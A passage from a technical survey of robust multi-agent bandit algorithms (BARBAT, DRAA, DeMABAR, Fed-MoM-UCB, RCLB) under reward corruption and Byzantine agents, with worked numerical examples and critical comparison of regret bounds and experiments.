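With M agents, the bound on total regret has a corruption term of MC, because each arm's estimate comes from only a few agents but all M agents act on it. Liu and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could close the gap to the lower bound of order C without much more communication. Their own algorithm sends only about K numbers per epoch, and K log T in total, because there are at most as many agents as the K arms and each agent reports only on its own share of the arms.

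*Distributed Robust Bandits With Efficient Communication* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that become active at arbitrary times, such as web servers that can learn only when visitors arrive, and whose rewards may be corrupted. Its algorithm, RDAAE, is a robust form of arm elimination in which each message contains a single number, such as an arm's index or a reward. Regret and the amount of communication both increase gradually with the corruption, so an adversary can also make the agents communicate more, which it cannot do under the leader's fixed schedule.

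### Agents with different arms

Agents can't divide up the arms freely if each can pull only some of them. Ghaffari and colleagues designed the DRAA algorithm for this case. Before each epoch, each agent sorts its own arms into active and bad ones, and it gives the bad ones fewer pulls. After the epoch, the agents combine their data on the arms they share.

Agents with fewer arms can pull each one more often, and the algorithm has to account for this when it combines their averages. Suppose one server can show two products, another can show ten, and both can show product A. If each server explores its products equally for 1,000 rounds, the first shows A 500 times and the second shows it 100 times. If the adversary erases all of the second server's purchases of A, about 30, a simple mean of the two servers' averages falls by 0.15. Weighting each average by the number of showings reduces the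 error to 0.05. Ghaffari and colleagues use a weighted average for this reason.

The corruption term in DRAA's total regret bound is of order (M/M_min) × C, where M is the number of agents and M_min is the smallest number of agents that share any one arm. The actual loss may be smaller than this bound. The factor M/M_min would arise if all M agents acted on an average produced by only M_min of them, but an agent that cannot pull the arm is not misled by its average.

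### Trusting the best arm

*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) develops BARBAR into BARBAT, where the added T stands for "Best Arm gets Trust". BARBAT also sets its epoch lengths in advance, with epoch s lasting about Kλ × 4^(s−1) rounds. As in BARBAR, most arms get λ/G(a)² pulls. The arm with the highest average reward in the previous epoch gets the rest.

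Gupta and colleagues had already found that a similar rule removes the factor K if the agent is given the smallest gap, Δ. The agent can then pull the previous epoch's best-performing arm 4^s times and every other arm λ/Δ² times. BARBAT does not need the gap as an input.

In the example with ten arms, epoch 5 now lasts 2,560λ rounds, ignoring slow changes in λ. The budget of 265λ that caused BARBAR to fail lowers the good arm's average by about a tenth. The other arms still look far worse, and the regret in epoch 6 is about 11λ instead of 9,216λ. To make all arms look equal, the adversary would need 2,560λ. The regret in epoch 6 would then be 9,216λ, less than four times the budget.

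Trusting the wrong arm is risky because the agent may pull it for most of a long epoch. BARBAT therefore lowers the permitted failure probability each epoch, keeping it below one divided by the epoch's length. The expected loss from such failures is then at most about one unit of reward per epoch. Setting the probability this way also means the agent does not need to know T. In early epochs, the agent may trust an inferior arm because it cannot yet distinguish it from the best one. This adds regret of order K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ)/Δ, which does not grow with T.

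For one agent, the remaining terms are C and the sum of log T × log(KT)/Δ(a) over the inferior arms. Hu and Chen present this result as the answer to the open problem of removing the factor K. Liu and colleagues had removed it four years earlier, but their result had K/Δ where this one has the sum of 1/Δ(a). For the shop, K/Δ is 150 and the sum of 1/Δ(a) is 60. The difference is larger when many arms are poor and one is nearly as good as the best.

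### BARBAT with many agents

The multi-agent version needs no leader. All agents use the same probabilities, and each does 1/M of the exploring. At the end of an epoch, every agent broadcasts its total reward for each arm, so they all calculate the same new gap estimates. The corruption term in the agents' total regret is C, so the total matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and each agent incurs 1/M of it. DeMABAR, by Hu and colleagues, adapts this approach to agents that can communicate only with their neighbours.

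In the shop with 50 servers and three products, the first six epochs last about 270, 1,200, 5,100, 22,000, 94,000 and 400,000 rounds. After a million rounds, the seventh is still running, so each server has broadcast its results only six times. The group has sent about 15,000 messages, compared with about 2.5 billion under CO-UCB.

With the constants from the proof, however, the algorithm explores for a long time. Even if no one interferes and it always favours the right product, each server loses roughly 10,000 sales over the million rounds, more than the bound of about 6,600 for a server that runs UCB alone. Smaller constants would reduce the loss, but the proof would no longer apply.

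In return, the servers are hard to mislead. According to the bound on the attack by Zuo and colleagues, changes totalling about 6,000 purchases are enough to steer CO-UCB to the worst product. Under multi-agent BARBAT, an adversary with the same budget that moves first can shift an average by only about 0.005 in the fourth epoch, when the servers receive 1.1 million visitors. It can shift the averages further in earlier epochs, but the differences between products would still be below the minimum gap estimate, so the servers would keep exploring all three equally.

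### Total and individual regret

The table gives bounds on total regret, omitting constants and logarithms of K and M. All the bounds assume that the adversary moves first, and none of the algorithms needs C as an input.

| Algorithm | Total regret | Communication | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer elimination, Lykouris and colleagues | KC × sum of 1/Δ(a), times logarithms of T | None | One agent |
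| BARBAR, Gupta and colleagues | KC + sum of log²T/Δ(a) | None | One agent; T known |
| Leader-follower algorithm, Liu and colleagues | MC + K log²T/Δ | About K log T numbers in total | Identical arms; M ≤ K; T known |
| DRAA, Ghaffari and colleagues | C + K log²T/Δ with identical arms; otherwise the corruption term is (M/M_min) × C | Each agent shares its results after every epoch | Arms may differ |
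| Multi-agent BARBAT, Hu and Chen | C + sum of log²T/Δ(a) + K log²(1/Δ)/Δ | About M log(MT) broadcasts of K numbers each | Identical arms; T not needed |

The communication figures are in different units, because Hu and Chen count a broadcast as one message however many numbers it contains. Multi-agent BARBAT sends about MK log T numbers, M times as many as the leader-follower algorithm. For 100 products and 50 servers, that is 5,000 numbers per epoch instead of 100 to 200. Liu and colleagues had predicted that a multi-agent version of BARBAR would need this much communication.

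Later papers have also restated the 2021 regret bound in ways that make it hard to compare. Liu and colleagues' bound, MC + K log²T/Δ, is for the total regret of all agents, but the preprint by Hu and Chen lists it beside bounds for individual agents, such as C/M + K log²T/(MΔ). The corruption term therefore appears to have improved by a factor of M², or 2,500 for 50 servers. In total regret, it improved from MC to C, a factor of 50, and the other term stayed essentially the same.

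The slides for the conference version, Hu and Chen's *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, give C + K log²T/Δ, the original bound for a single agent, for what appears to be the same algorithm. With M agents, dividing the original bound by M gives an average of C + K log²T/(MΔ) per agent, but doesn't guarantee that any particular agent does this well.

### Methods based on regularised optimisation

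For a single agent, there is another way to reach a corruption term of order C. Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) algorithms keep a running estimate L(a) of the total loss each arm would have caused so far. In every round, they choose the probabilities that minimise the expected value of this loss plus a penalty, the regulariser, which discourages them from concentrating on a few arms too soon. In Tsallis-INF, an algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin, the result is

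p(a) = 4 / (η(L(a) − x))²,

where η shrinks in proportion to 1/√t and the agent finds x numerically so that the probabilities add up to 1. After t rounds, the loss of an inferior arm exceeds that of the best arm by about tΔ(a), so its probability is of order 1/(tΔ(a)²). Like BARBAR, the algorithm pulls arms in proportion to the inverse square of their gaps, but it adjusts the probabilities after every single reward.

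Without corruption, FTRL's regret grows with log T rather than log²T. FTRL also has a guarantee of order √(KT) if the adversary controls all rewards, as long as regret is calculated from the rewards the adversary produces. The published FTRL bounds for corrupted rewards also use this definition of regret, and their corruption term is only of order √(KC log T/Δ). Liu and colleagues show that converting such a bound to regret based on the true averages adds a term of order C, so FTRL's dependence on the budget is no better by that measure.

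FTRL is hard to run in parallel because it constantly adjusts its probabilities. When 50 servers choose at the same time, none of them can use the others' latest rewards. To stay close to the single-agent algorithm, they would have to share observations and recalculate the probabilities every round. Liu and colleagues put the amount of communication at order MKT, which is linear in T. If the servers waited until the end of an epoch, they would be using outdated probabilities, and the usual proof would not apply. BARBAT's agents already keep their probabilities fixed for a whole epoch, so they can divide the work without changing the algorithm.

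Several research groups have developed cooperative versions of Exp3, a related algorithm that also adjusts its probabilities after each reward. Some allow for delayed messages, but according to Liu and colleagues, the regret of all these cooperative versions is of order √T even when the rewards are almost clean.

FTRL also takes more computing time, because the agent has to solve an optimisation problem in each round. Outside the ordinary bandit problem, its guarantees usually require a single best arm.

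### Tests on simulated agents

Hu and Chen compared multi-agent BARBAT with DRAA and with two methods in which each agent runs BARBAR or FTRL on its own. They simulated ten agents over 50,000 rounds, with 12 or 16 arms and a corruption budget of 2,000 or 5,000, and averaged 50 runs for each of the four combinations. Multi-agent BARBAT had the lowest individual regret in all four, and its regret increased least when the budget rose.

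The comparison with FTRL partly measures the benefit of cooperation, since the FTRL agents learned from a tenth of the data. Other tests in the same work compare the methods on equal terms. In one, pulling an arm also reveals the rewards of some other arms. In another, the agent pulls three or four arms at once. Versions of BARBAT had lower regret than the FTRL algorithms in both, with the same numbers of arms and the same budgets.

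The budgets were small relative to the amount of data. Ten agents make 500,000 pulls in 50,000 rounds, so a budget of 5,000 can reverse at most 1% of the rewards.

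## Filtering false reports between neighbouring agents

Unlike an adversary with a corruption budget, a Byzantine agent can lie as much and as often as it likes. DRAA and multi-agent BARBAT combine the agents' data by averaging, which gives no protection against such lies. Suppose each of the 50 servers reports its sales rate for product A and takes the mean of all the reports. If 49 servers report 0.30, the last one can bring the mean down to 0.10 by reporting −9.7. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that a single Byzantine participant can give any weighted average whatever value it wants, as long as its report has some weight. The participant uses the other reports to calculate what it must send.

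The servers could reject −9.7, because a sales rate can't be negative. But a hostile server can stay within the valid range by reporting 0 for A and 1 for B, which changes the means to 0.2940 for A and 0.2944 for B. One hostile server among 50 has then made B look like the best product, and it can repeat the false report in every round.

### Trimming the extremes

A trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports before averaging. Suppose an agent receives seven reports of an arm's average reward: 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.55 from honest agents, and 1.0 from each of two Byzantine agents. The ordinary mean is 0.65. If the agent drops the two highest and the two lowest reports, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.55 remain, and their mean is 0.53.

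The liars gain nothing by exaggerating, since 1.0 and 1,000 have the same effect. A more moderate lie may survive the trimming, but if at most f reports are false and the agent drops f from each end, any false report that survives falls between two honest ones. The agent has dropped f reports above it, and at most f − 1 of those are false, so at least one honest report is higher. By the same argument, at least one is lower. In the example, the mean of the honest reports is 0.512, and the trimmed mean stays between 0.497 and 0.527 whatever the two liars send.

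The liars can still exploit the differences between honest reports, which come from chance and shrink as the agents collect more rewards. After 100 showings of product A, a server's average is typically off by about 0.05, more than the gap between A and B. After 10,000 showings, the typical error is about 0.005.

*Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) studies this rule in networks whose members try to agree on a number by repeatedly averaging their neighbours' values. It shows that agreement requires more than 3f members and at least 2f + 1 incoming links for each. Bandit agents have an easier task because they do not need to agree, and each can find the best arm from its own rewards if its neighbours are no help.

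### Early versions for bandits

Dubey and Pentland (2020), in *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making*, applied trimming to individual rewards. In their model, a Byzantine agent replaces each reward it sends, with probability ε, by a random draw from some fixed distribution. This is a mild form of Byzantine behaviour, because the agent does not adapt its lies to what the others do. Recipients use half of the rewards for an arm to find a range that contains most of them, and average those rewards in the other half that fall within this range. They then run UCB with a bonus that allows for the remaining error. In the regret bound, the gap Δ(a) shrinks to Δ(a) − 2σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, so the guarantee holds only if √ε is below Δ/(2σ). (The paper states the condition without the square root, which is too lenient.)

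In the shop, this allows about one false reward in 2,100, whereas with a plain average of valid rewards, B overtakes A only when about one in 51 is false. Trimming cannot help here because every reward is 0 or 1, and a false purchase looks the same as a real one. It helps when each agent reports an average, because honest averages are close together and a very false report stands out.

Dubey and Pentland tested their method on 200 agents in random networks, with five arms and ε = 0.001. Total regret was far lower than when the agents ran UCB alone. The paper also presents a privacy algorithm in which agents add random noise to the averages they share. It leaves open how to combine the two methods, since the privacy method needs summaries and the trimming method needs individual rewards.

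*One More Step Towards Reality* (Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary that can adapt to earlier rewards and choices but can change each transmitted reward by at most ε, a limit the agents do not know. A few well-connected agents explore with a version of BARBAR's epochs, and the others copy their choices and send back the rewards. If messages can travel γ steps through the network, the regret bound contains a term of order KMTγε, which grows linearly with T. The bound is useful only for very small changes, so it guarantees nothing for the shop, where erasing a purchase changes the reward by 1.

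The experiment used 50 agents, ten arms and 500 rounds. The best arm was better than the others by 0.5, while the changes were random and never exceeded 0.01. The algorithm had lower regret than cooperative UCB, but changes this small could not have hidden the best arm.

### A UCB algorithm that trims its neighbours' averages

The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues allows Byzantine agents to send anything at all. In every round, each agent sends its neighbours its count n(a) and average m(a) for every arm, based only on its own pulls. For each arm, the recipient then

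1. ignores every neighbour whose count, multiplied by a constant κ between 1 and 2, is below its own count;
2. drops the f highest and f lowest of the remaining averages, if more than 2f remain, and takes the mean of the rest and its own average, all with equal weight;
3. uses its own average alone if 2f or fewer remain;
4. adds the bonus √(2g log t / n(a)), where n(a) is its own count.

It pulls the arm with the highest total. If R neighbours' averages survive the trimming, the factor g is

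g = κ/4 + κ/(4(R + 1)) + 1/(R + 1)².

When the agent relies on its own average alone, g is 1 and the algorithm is ordinary UCB.

The count check is necessary because trimming only ensures that any remaining false report lies between two honest averages. If one of those averages came from only three pulls, it could be far from the arm's true mean. A Byzantine agent can pass the check by inventing a large count, but this doesn't give it more influence, as it would in a pooled average, because all remaining reports have the same weight.

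The agents never share their filtered estimates. Zhu and colleagues show what would happen if they did, using four connected agents and an arm with an average reward of 1/2. One agent is Byzantine and always reports 1/3. Each honest agent receives three reports and keeps the middle one, which is sometimes the false one. If the agents carry the filtered estimate into the next round and share it, its small error comes back to them in their neighbours' reports. The expected estimate never rises above 11/24, which is about 0.04 too low. When agents share only averages of their own rewards, earlier filtering errors don't enter the reports, and the error shrinks as the agents collect more rewards.

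### What an agent gains over learning alone

On any network, each honest agent's regret bound is no higher than it would be for UCB alone. Any improvement comes from g. In the shop example, suppose all servers are connected, f = 10 and κ = 1.5. If every neighbour passes the count check, 29 of the 49 reports remain after filtering, and g is about 0.39. The bound on a server's regret then falls from about 6,600 lost sales to about 2,600. If the forty honest servers could pool their data safely, the bound would be about 165 lost sales each.

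More neighbours would hardly help, because g never falls below κ/4. This floor comes from the proof, which allows one neighbour's average to get nearly half of the total weight, although that cannot happen. Each false report that survives the filter falls between two honest reports that the agent has dropped, and a different pair is available for each false report. The estimate can therefore be written as a weighted average of honest reports with no weight above 1/(R + 1).

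The condition of 3f + 1 neighbours ensures that cooperation helps. The honest agent that has pulled a given arm least often ignores at most f neighbours, all of them Byzantine, because all its honest neighbours pass the count check. At least 2f + 1 neighbours remain, and at least one is left after trimming. That agent's g is therefore below 1, so the bound on total regret is strictly lower than without cooperation.

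This guarantees very little, because the other agents may all have to rely only on their own data. In the shop, the argument guarantees a g of about 0.40 for one server, but g could be 1 for the other 39 honest servers, so the guaranteed saving is only 1.5% of the total. In practice, servers that follow the same algorithm should have similar counts, and most of them should benefit. If links appear and disappear at random and the agents do not always have 3f + 1 neighbours, the proven saving no longer grows with T.

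### DeMABAR

Hu and colleagues presented DeMABAR at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026. It combines a trimmed mean with BARBAR's epoch sampling, and its guarantee improves with the number of neighbours. All agents start and end their epochs together, and each epoch's length is set in advance. An agent shares data with every agent within a chosen distance w in the network, so w = 2 includes its neighbours' neighbours. H is the number of agents within this distance, including the agent itself, and α is the share of corrupt agents among them that the filter should tolerate, which must be below one half.

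In each epoch, an agent

1. pulls each arm at random with planned frequencies, doing about 1/((1 − 2α)H) of the exploration that its estimated gaps require and giving the remaining rounds to the arm that looked best;
2. sends out its total reward and planned number of pulls for each arm, which the other agents forward over w rounds;
3. rejects reports based on fewer planned pulls than it needs, or, if fewer than (1 − 2α)H would remain, readmits them all and lowers its requirement to the smallest count;
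4. drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest averages until about (1 − 2α)H are left, and takes their mean;
5. updates its estimated gaps and starts the next epoch with new data.

Two honest agents' gap estimates can differ by a factor of up to 4, so one may need 16 times as many pulls of an arm as the other. Each agent therefore pulls inferior arms up to 16 times as often as its own estimate requires. This ensures that its reports pass its neighbours' count checks.

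Let β be the largest share of corrupted agents around any agent. In a network where everyone has the same H and β is at most α, each agent's regret is at most of order

1/(1 − 2α) × (sum of log²(MT) / (HΔ(a)) + K log(MT) log(1/Δ) / (HΔ)),

where the sum is over the inferior arms. The corruption budget does not appear. The adversary may change the rewards of the corrupted agents as much as it likes, and it may see their pulls first. This covers the attack by Zuo and colleagues that steers every agent by altering one agent's rewards, as long as the filter tolerates at least one corrupted agent.

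If β is above α, some corrupted reports can survive, and the bound gains a term of order

C / ((1 − 2α)H).

DeMABAR never permanently drops an arm, so the effect of past corruption fades as it does in BARBAR. This part of the guarantee holds only if the adversary moves first. For 50 connected servers with α = 1/5 and a budget of 1,000, the corruption term is about 33 sales per server, ignoring constants. When agents have different numbers of neighbours, the smallest neighbourhood determines the corruption term for every agent.

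### The price of tolerance

The factor 1/(1 − 2α) arises because the filter also discards honest reports. With 50 reports and α = 1/5, it drops the ten highest and the ten lowest and keeps 30. To make the mean of 30 reports as accurate as the mean of 50, each server must collect 50/30, or 1.67, times as much data. The factor is 3 for α = 1/3 and 10 for α = 0.45, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half. The agents need this extra data even if nobody is lying. An operator who expects few corrupted agents should therefore choose a small α, but if the true share exceeds α, the regret depends on C again.

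The proof is also flawed because it treats the weights of the honest reports as fixed in advance, although they depend on which reports happen to be high or low. It therefore leaves out a bias. Suppose ten of the 50 servers report impossibly high sales rates. The filter drops those ten and the ten lowest honest reports, which leaves the 30 highest of the 40 honest ones. Their mean is too high by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of a single server's average. Adding more servers in the same proportions does not reduce this bias, which shrinks only as each server collects more data. Zhu and colleagues' proof also treats the weights as fixed.

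Additional neighbours must therefore stop helping at some point, consistent with the lower bound of order β√T that Mitra and colleagues proved for honest agents. This makes little difference with 50 servers, because DeMABAR's confidence radius is more than ten times the bias. The stated bound would fail only in neighbourhoods of many thousands of agents.

### When an agent's own rewards are false

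An agent may follow the algorithm honestly while an adversary alters the rewards it observes. Suppose the adversary makes server 1 see no sales of A and a sale at every showing of B. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm always includes server 1's own average in its estimate. If 29 neighbours each report 0.30 for A and 0.28 for B, server 1 estimates 0.290 for A and 0.304 for B. It therefore prefers B, although all its neighbours' reports are correct.

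DeMABAR treats an agent's own report like those of its neighbours. Server 1 puts its averages of 0 and 1 on the same lists as the other 49 servers' averages, and drops them if they are among the extremes. It learns from its neighbours that A is the best product, and makes real sales by showing A even though A is not the best in its own records. A server working alone could not do this, so cooperation here protects an agent as well as speeding up its learning, provided that most of its neighbours observe true rewards.

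### Choosing between the two algorithms

Byzantine agents can alter the messages they forward, so in that setting Hu and colleagues set w = 1 and let agents use reports only from their immediate neighbours. The bound for β ≤ α then applies to every honest agent.

| | Decentralised UCB, Zhu and colleagues | DeMABAR with w = 1, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of an honest agent | At most the sum of 8 log T / Δ(a); at best about a quarter of that | Of order 1/(1 − 2α) × (sum of log²(MT) / (HΔ(a)) + K log(MT) log(1/Δ) / (HΔ)) |
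| Number of broadcasts | MT | About M log(MT) |
| Needed in advance | f and a choice of κ | α, T, M and the sizes of the neighbourhoods |
| Agent whose own rewards are corrupted | No protection | Protected if the corrupted share is at most α |

Over a million rounds, the 50 servers make 50 million broadcasts under the UCB algorithm. Under DeMABAR with α = 1/5 and the constants from the proof, they make only 250, because the first five epochs last about 320,000 rounds and the sixth is still running at the end. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their agents could also communicate once per block of rounds, though this would make a constant in the regret larger.

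DeMABAR's regret has an extra logarithmic factor, so an agent needs enough neighbours to offset it. With α = 1/5, a million rounds and 50 servers, log²(MT) / ((1 − 2α)H) equals log T when H is about 38 agents. DeMABAR compares much worse once the constants are included. The servers would show the three products equally often in all six epochs, and each would lose about 40,000 sales, which is six times the bound for a server that runs UCB alone.

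In both algorithms, each agent also judges its neighbours independently. *Decentralized Blockchain-based Robust Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2024) instead relies on a pool of validators, who use digital signatures to reach agreement.

### Tests with lying agents

Zhu and colleagues ran most of their tests on four arms with average rewards of 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3, over 10,000 rounds and 50 runs. The Byzantine agents reported 0.4 for the best arm and 0.5 for the second best, and copied an honest agent's count to look credible. One network had five agents, including one liar, and each possible link existed with probability 0.8. Every honest agent in it had lower regret than under UCB alone, even though some agents probably had fewer than the 3f + 1 = 4 neighbours that the theorem requires.

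In fixed networks of ten agents, two of them liars, more links meant lower regret. When the links changed at random in every round, cooperation sometimes led to higher regret than UCB alone. The theorems allow this because they compare upper bounds on regret, not the regret itself. In another test, two changing networks both averaged 4.5 neighbours per agent, but regret was much lower in the one that guaranteed every honest agent at least four. Two older algorithms that pass on filtered estimates were also tested with a trimmed mean added. With one liar among ten connected agents, the regret of both appeared to grow linearly.

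In another test, ten advertising firms chose among 20 advertisements. In the stronger of two attacks, the hostile firms knew everything, including which reported averages each honest firm would consider. They sent the second-lowest of those averages for the best advertisement and the second-highest for the others, to do the most harm without standing out. The honest firms did about as well against this attack as against a crude one that used random errors. Zhu and colleagues reduced regret considerably by shrinking the confidence bonus to about a third of the size used in their proof, but they have no proof for that version.

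Hu and colleagues tested DeMABAR with α = 1/3 over 50,000 rounds, again with 50 runs. Average rewards ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01. They compared DeMABAR with Zhu and colleagues' algorithm and with agents that ran BARBAR or FTRL alone. When all agents could communicate directly, they also compared it with DRAA and multi-agent BARBAT.

| Agents under attack | Budgets with 10 arms | Budgets with 20 arms |
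|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 1,500 and 2,000 | 3,000 and 4,000 |
| 3 of 10 | 6,000 and 8,000 | 12,000 and 16,000 |

DeMABAR had the lowest total regret in these tests. The regret of Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, which was not designed for corrupted observations, grew almost linearly. DeMABAR also had the lowest total regret in a sparser network where the adversary could reach every agent.

According to the paper, the adversary turned rewards of exactly 1 into 0, but normally distributed rewards with these averages and so little noise would almost never reach 1. Either the rewards or the attack must have differed from the description. The tested version also set the amount of exploration with a constant about 84 times smaller than the proof requires, so the theorem does not cover it.

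In the last test, two agents in the sparser network were Byzantine, and no honest agent had more than one of them as a neighbour. The Byzantine agents either inflated their counts and reversed their averages, reporting 0.9 as 0.1, or added random errors. DeMABAR again had the lowest regret, but agents that ran FTRL alone did about as well. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network was too small for cooperation to help much. The low noise may be another reason, since a single pull usually revealed an arm's average to within 0.02 and neighbours' reports could add little.

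## Robust estimation at a central server

Filtering between neighbours protects an agent only if most of the reports it receives are honest. If one of the shop's servers exchanges results with only four others, three liars among them can control its estimates, even if the rest of the network is honest. A central server, here called the coordinator to distinguish it from the shop's own servers, avoids this problem by collecting all reports, so that only the overall share of Byzantine agents matters. Among 50 agents, 25 would have to lie to equal the number of honest ones. The coordinator can also tell every agent how often to pull each arm. All reports about an arm then count equally, so a liar gains nothing by falsely claiming a large number of pulls.

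The drawback is that the coordinator's errors affect every agent. If it wrongly drops product A, all 50 servers stop showing it, whereas under DeMABAR, the decentralised algorithm by Hu and colleagues, each agent makes its own estimates. The agents also have to trust the coordinator. Because the coordinator observes no rewards of its own, it cannot learn reliably if half or more of the agents are Byzantine.

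### The median of several averages

Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin (2022), in *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks*, propose Fed-MoM-UCB, an elimination algorithm (MoM stands for "median of means"). The coordinator randomly divides the agents into groups, averages the reports within each group, and takes the median of the group averages.

Suppose ten agents form five pairs. Eight honest agents report sales rates near 0.30 for product A, and two liars report 100. If the liars are in different pairs, two pair averages are about 50 and the other three are near 0.30. The median of the five averages is then the highest of those three.

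One Byzantine agent can corrupt the average of its whole group, so the coordinator needs more than twice as many groups as Byzantine agents. If α is the share of Byzantine agents, each group must have fewer than 1/(2α) members, or at most two for α = 0.2. Larger groups average out more of the differences between honest agents but leave fewer groups for the median. For α = 0.2, Demirel and colleagues get the best guarantee with groups of one, which means taking the median of all reports.

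The algorithm works in phases. By the end of a phase, every agent has pulled each remaining arm s times and sends its averages to the coordinator. The coordinator drops an arm if its median plus a radius E is at most another arm's median minus E. The radius is

E = 2c × (σ/√s + σ_c) / √B,

where B is the number of agents per group, σ measures the noise in single rewards, and c depends on α and the grouping. The remaining term, σ_c, measures how much an arm's true average varies from agent to agent.

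### Honest differences that look like lies

In this model, the agents can all pull the same arms, but each has its own average reward for every arm. The aim is to find the best arm on average across the population. For example, a base station may have to choose one radio channel for a large area, using reports from devices in different places.

Suppose each of the shop's servers handles a different region, and a product's sales rate in a region typically differs from the national rate by 0.01. If a fifth of the servers report low sales of A, their reports may be false, or A may be unpopular in their regions. Data from more visitors would not show which is true, because it only makes each regional figure more precise. In the formula, σ/√s shrinks towards zero but σ_c stays the same. Adding servers doesn't help either, because the number of servers sending false reports grows in proportion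 and the groups cannot get any larger.

An arm is certain to be dropped only once its gap is at least 4E, so the proof cannot guarantee the removal of arms with gaps below

ω = 8cσ_c / √B.

Demirel and colleagues call ω the unavoidable error margin. With σ_c = 0.01 and α = 0.2, ω is 0.139, which is larger than the 0.10 gap between the best and worst products in the shop.

Some margin is unavoidable, but it could be smaller than this. If the regional differences follow a normal distribution and there are very many servers, false reports from a fifth of them can shift the median by at most about 0.32σ_c, or 0.003. With a radius of that size, the same elimination rule would drop every product more than 0.013 behind the best, including B, which is 0.02 behind.

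### Logarithmic regret relative to the margin

The regret bound for Fed-MoM-UCB is of order log T, but it uses a special definition of regret. The operator chooses a small extra tolerance ε. Pulling an arm whose gap is at most ω + ε counts as no regret at all, and for any other arm only the excess over ω + ε counts. (The definition also adds a charge for each message.)

In the shop, the proof requires about 80 servers for three products, a million rounds and a failure probability of 0.05. The radius E never falls below 0.035, so the coordinator drops a product only if it appears at least 0.069 worse than another. It will probably drop C after about 13,000 showings per server, but the gap between A and B is too small to justify dropping B. The servers then show A and B equally often until the end, and each server loses about 10,000 sales. These losses grow linearly with T but do not count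 as regret.

The logarithm itself comes from the number of agents. Each agent pulls an arm with gap Δ(a) above the margin at most about

64c²σ² / (B × (Δ(a) − ω)²)

times, apart from rounding up to the end of a phase, and this does not depend on T. But the proof needs a number of agents proportional to log(KT/δ), where δ is the failure probability, and every one of them has to explore. In the journal version, Saday, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Federated multi-armed bandits under Byzantine attacks*, improve the result: with high probability, regret relative to the nearly optimal arms stays bounded over time. They now call the limit a "discernibility margin".

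The 2022 experiments used ten arms with average rewards from 0.4 to 0.95 and compared Fed-MoM-UCB with Fed2-UCB, which takes the mean of all reports. In the first test, a fifth of the agents reported values near 0 for the three best arms and near 1 for the others. Fed2-UCB settled on a bad arm and its regret grew linearly, while Fed-MoM-UCB, with 89 agents, dropped all seven arms outside its tolerance.

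A milder attack lowered only the reports for the three best arms. With 20% liars, Fed2-UCB had lower regret than the robust algorithm, but with 25% it failed completely. This happened because liars who report about 0.05 for the best arm reduce its mean from 0.95 to 0.77 if they make up 20% of the agents, and to 0.725 if they make up 25%. Only the second value is below 0.75, the average of the best arm outside the tolerance.

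### Arms with features in common

An ordinary bandit algorithm has to try every arm, which is impractical for a shop with 10,000 products. In a linear bandit, agents can instead learn how much each known feature, such as price, discount or customer rating, contributes to sales. If x(a) is the vector of arm a's d features, its average reward is the inner product

μ(a) = θ₁x₁(a) + θ₂x₂(a) + … + θ_d x_d(a).

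The unknown vector θ is the same for all arms. If θ₂ is the effect of a discount, each time a discounted product is shown, the result helps to estimate the sales of every other discounted product. A single agent can achieve regret of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors, and this regret depends only logarithmically on the number of arms.

Mitra and colleagues designed the algorithm RCLB, short for "robust collaborative phased elimination for linear bandits", for M agents that face the same linear bandit. Its target precision ε starts at 1/2 and halves in each phase. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance in Fed-MoM-UCB.) In each phase:

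1. The coordinator chooses how to divide the pulls among the remaining arms so that even the least certain arm gets a good estimate. It can do this with roughly d different arms, however many remain.
2. It schedules about d log(1/δ)/ε² pulls and divides them equally among the agents, where δ is the permitted failure probability for one estimate.
3. Each honest agent estimates θ from its own rewards by least squares and sends this estimate to the coordinator. Byzantine agents send whatever they like.
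4. For each remaining arm, the coordinator calculates the average reward that each agent's estimate implies, and takes the median of these M values.
5. It drops every arm whose median is more than 2γ below the highest, where γ is a constant times (1 + α√M) × ε.

Mitra and colleagues found that combining the M vectors into one robust estimate of θ, and applying it to all arms, can add a factor of √d to the regret. Using a separate median for each arm avoids this factor, because each median is taken over single numbers rather than vectors.

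### Where the regret bound comes from

Each agent makes only 1/M of the pulls, so its own estimate of an arm's average reward has a standard deviation of about √M × ε. The median of M such estimates, of which a share α are false, has an error of order

(α + 1/√M) × √M × ε = (1 + α√M) × ε.

The 1 is the error that would remain if everyone were honest, and α√M is the bias that liars cause by all reporting on the same side of the truth. The proofs for trimmed means between neighbours left out this bias, whereas RCLB widens its confidence intervals to allow for it. The coordinator therefore needs to know α, or an upper limit on it, even though it can compute a median without it.

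With intervals this wide, the best arm survives with high probability, and every remaining arm has a gap of at most order (1 + α√M) × ε. Each agent makes about d/(Mε²) pulls in the phase, ignoring logarithms, so its regret in that phase is at most of order

d/(Mε²) × (1 + α√M) × ε = d(1 + α√M) / (Mε).

This doubles from one phase to the next, so the last phase dominates the total. That phase cannot be longer than T, which means that 1/ε is at most about √(MT/d). Substituting this gives each honest agent's regret over the whole run:

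(α + 1/√M) × √(dT).

The number of phases is of order log(MT), and the agents communicate with the coordinator only once per phase.

### How much cooperation still helps

An agent working alone has regret of order √(dT), so α + 1/√M is the fraction of that regret left when it cooperates. The table omits constants and logarithms. The third column gives the number of agents that would achieve the same regret by pooling their data if all of them were honest.

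| Byzantine share α | Remaining regret, M = 100 | Equivalent number of honest agents | Remaining regret, M = 400 | Limit for very large M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 44 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 11 | 25% | 20% |

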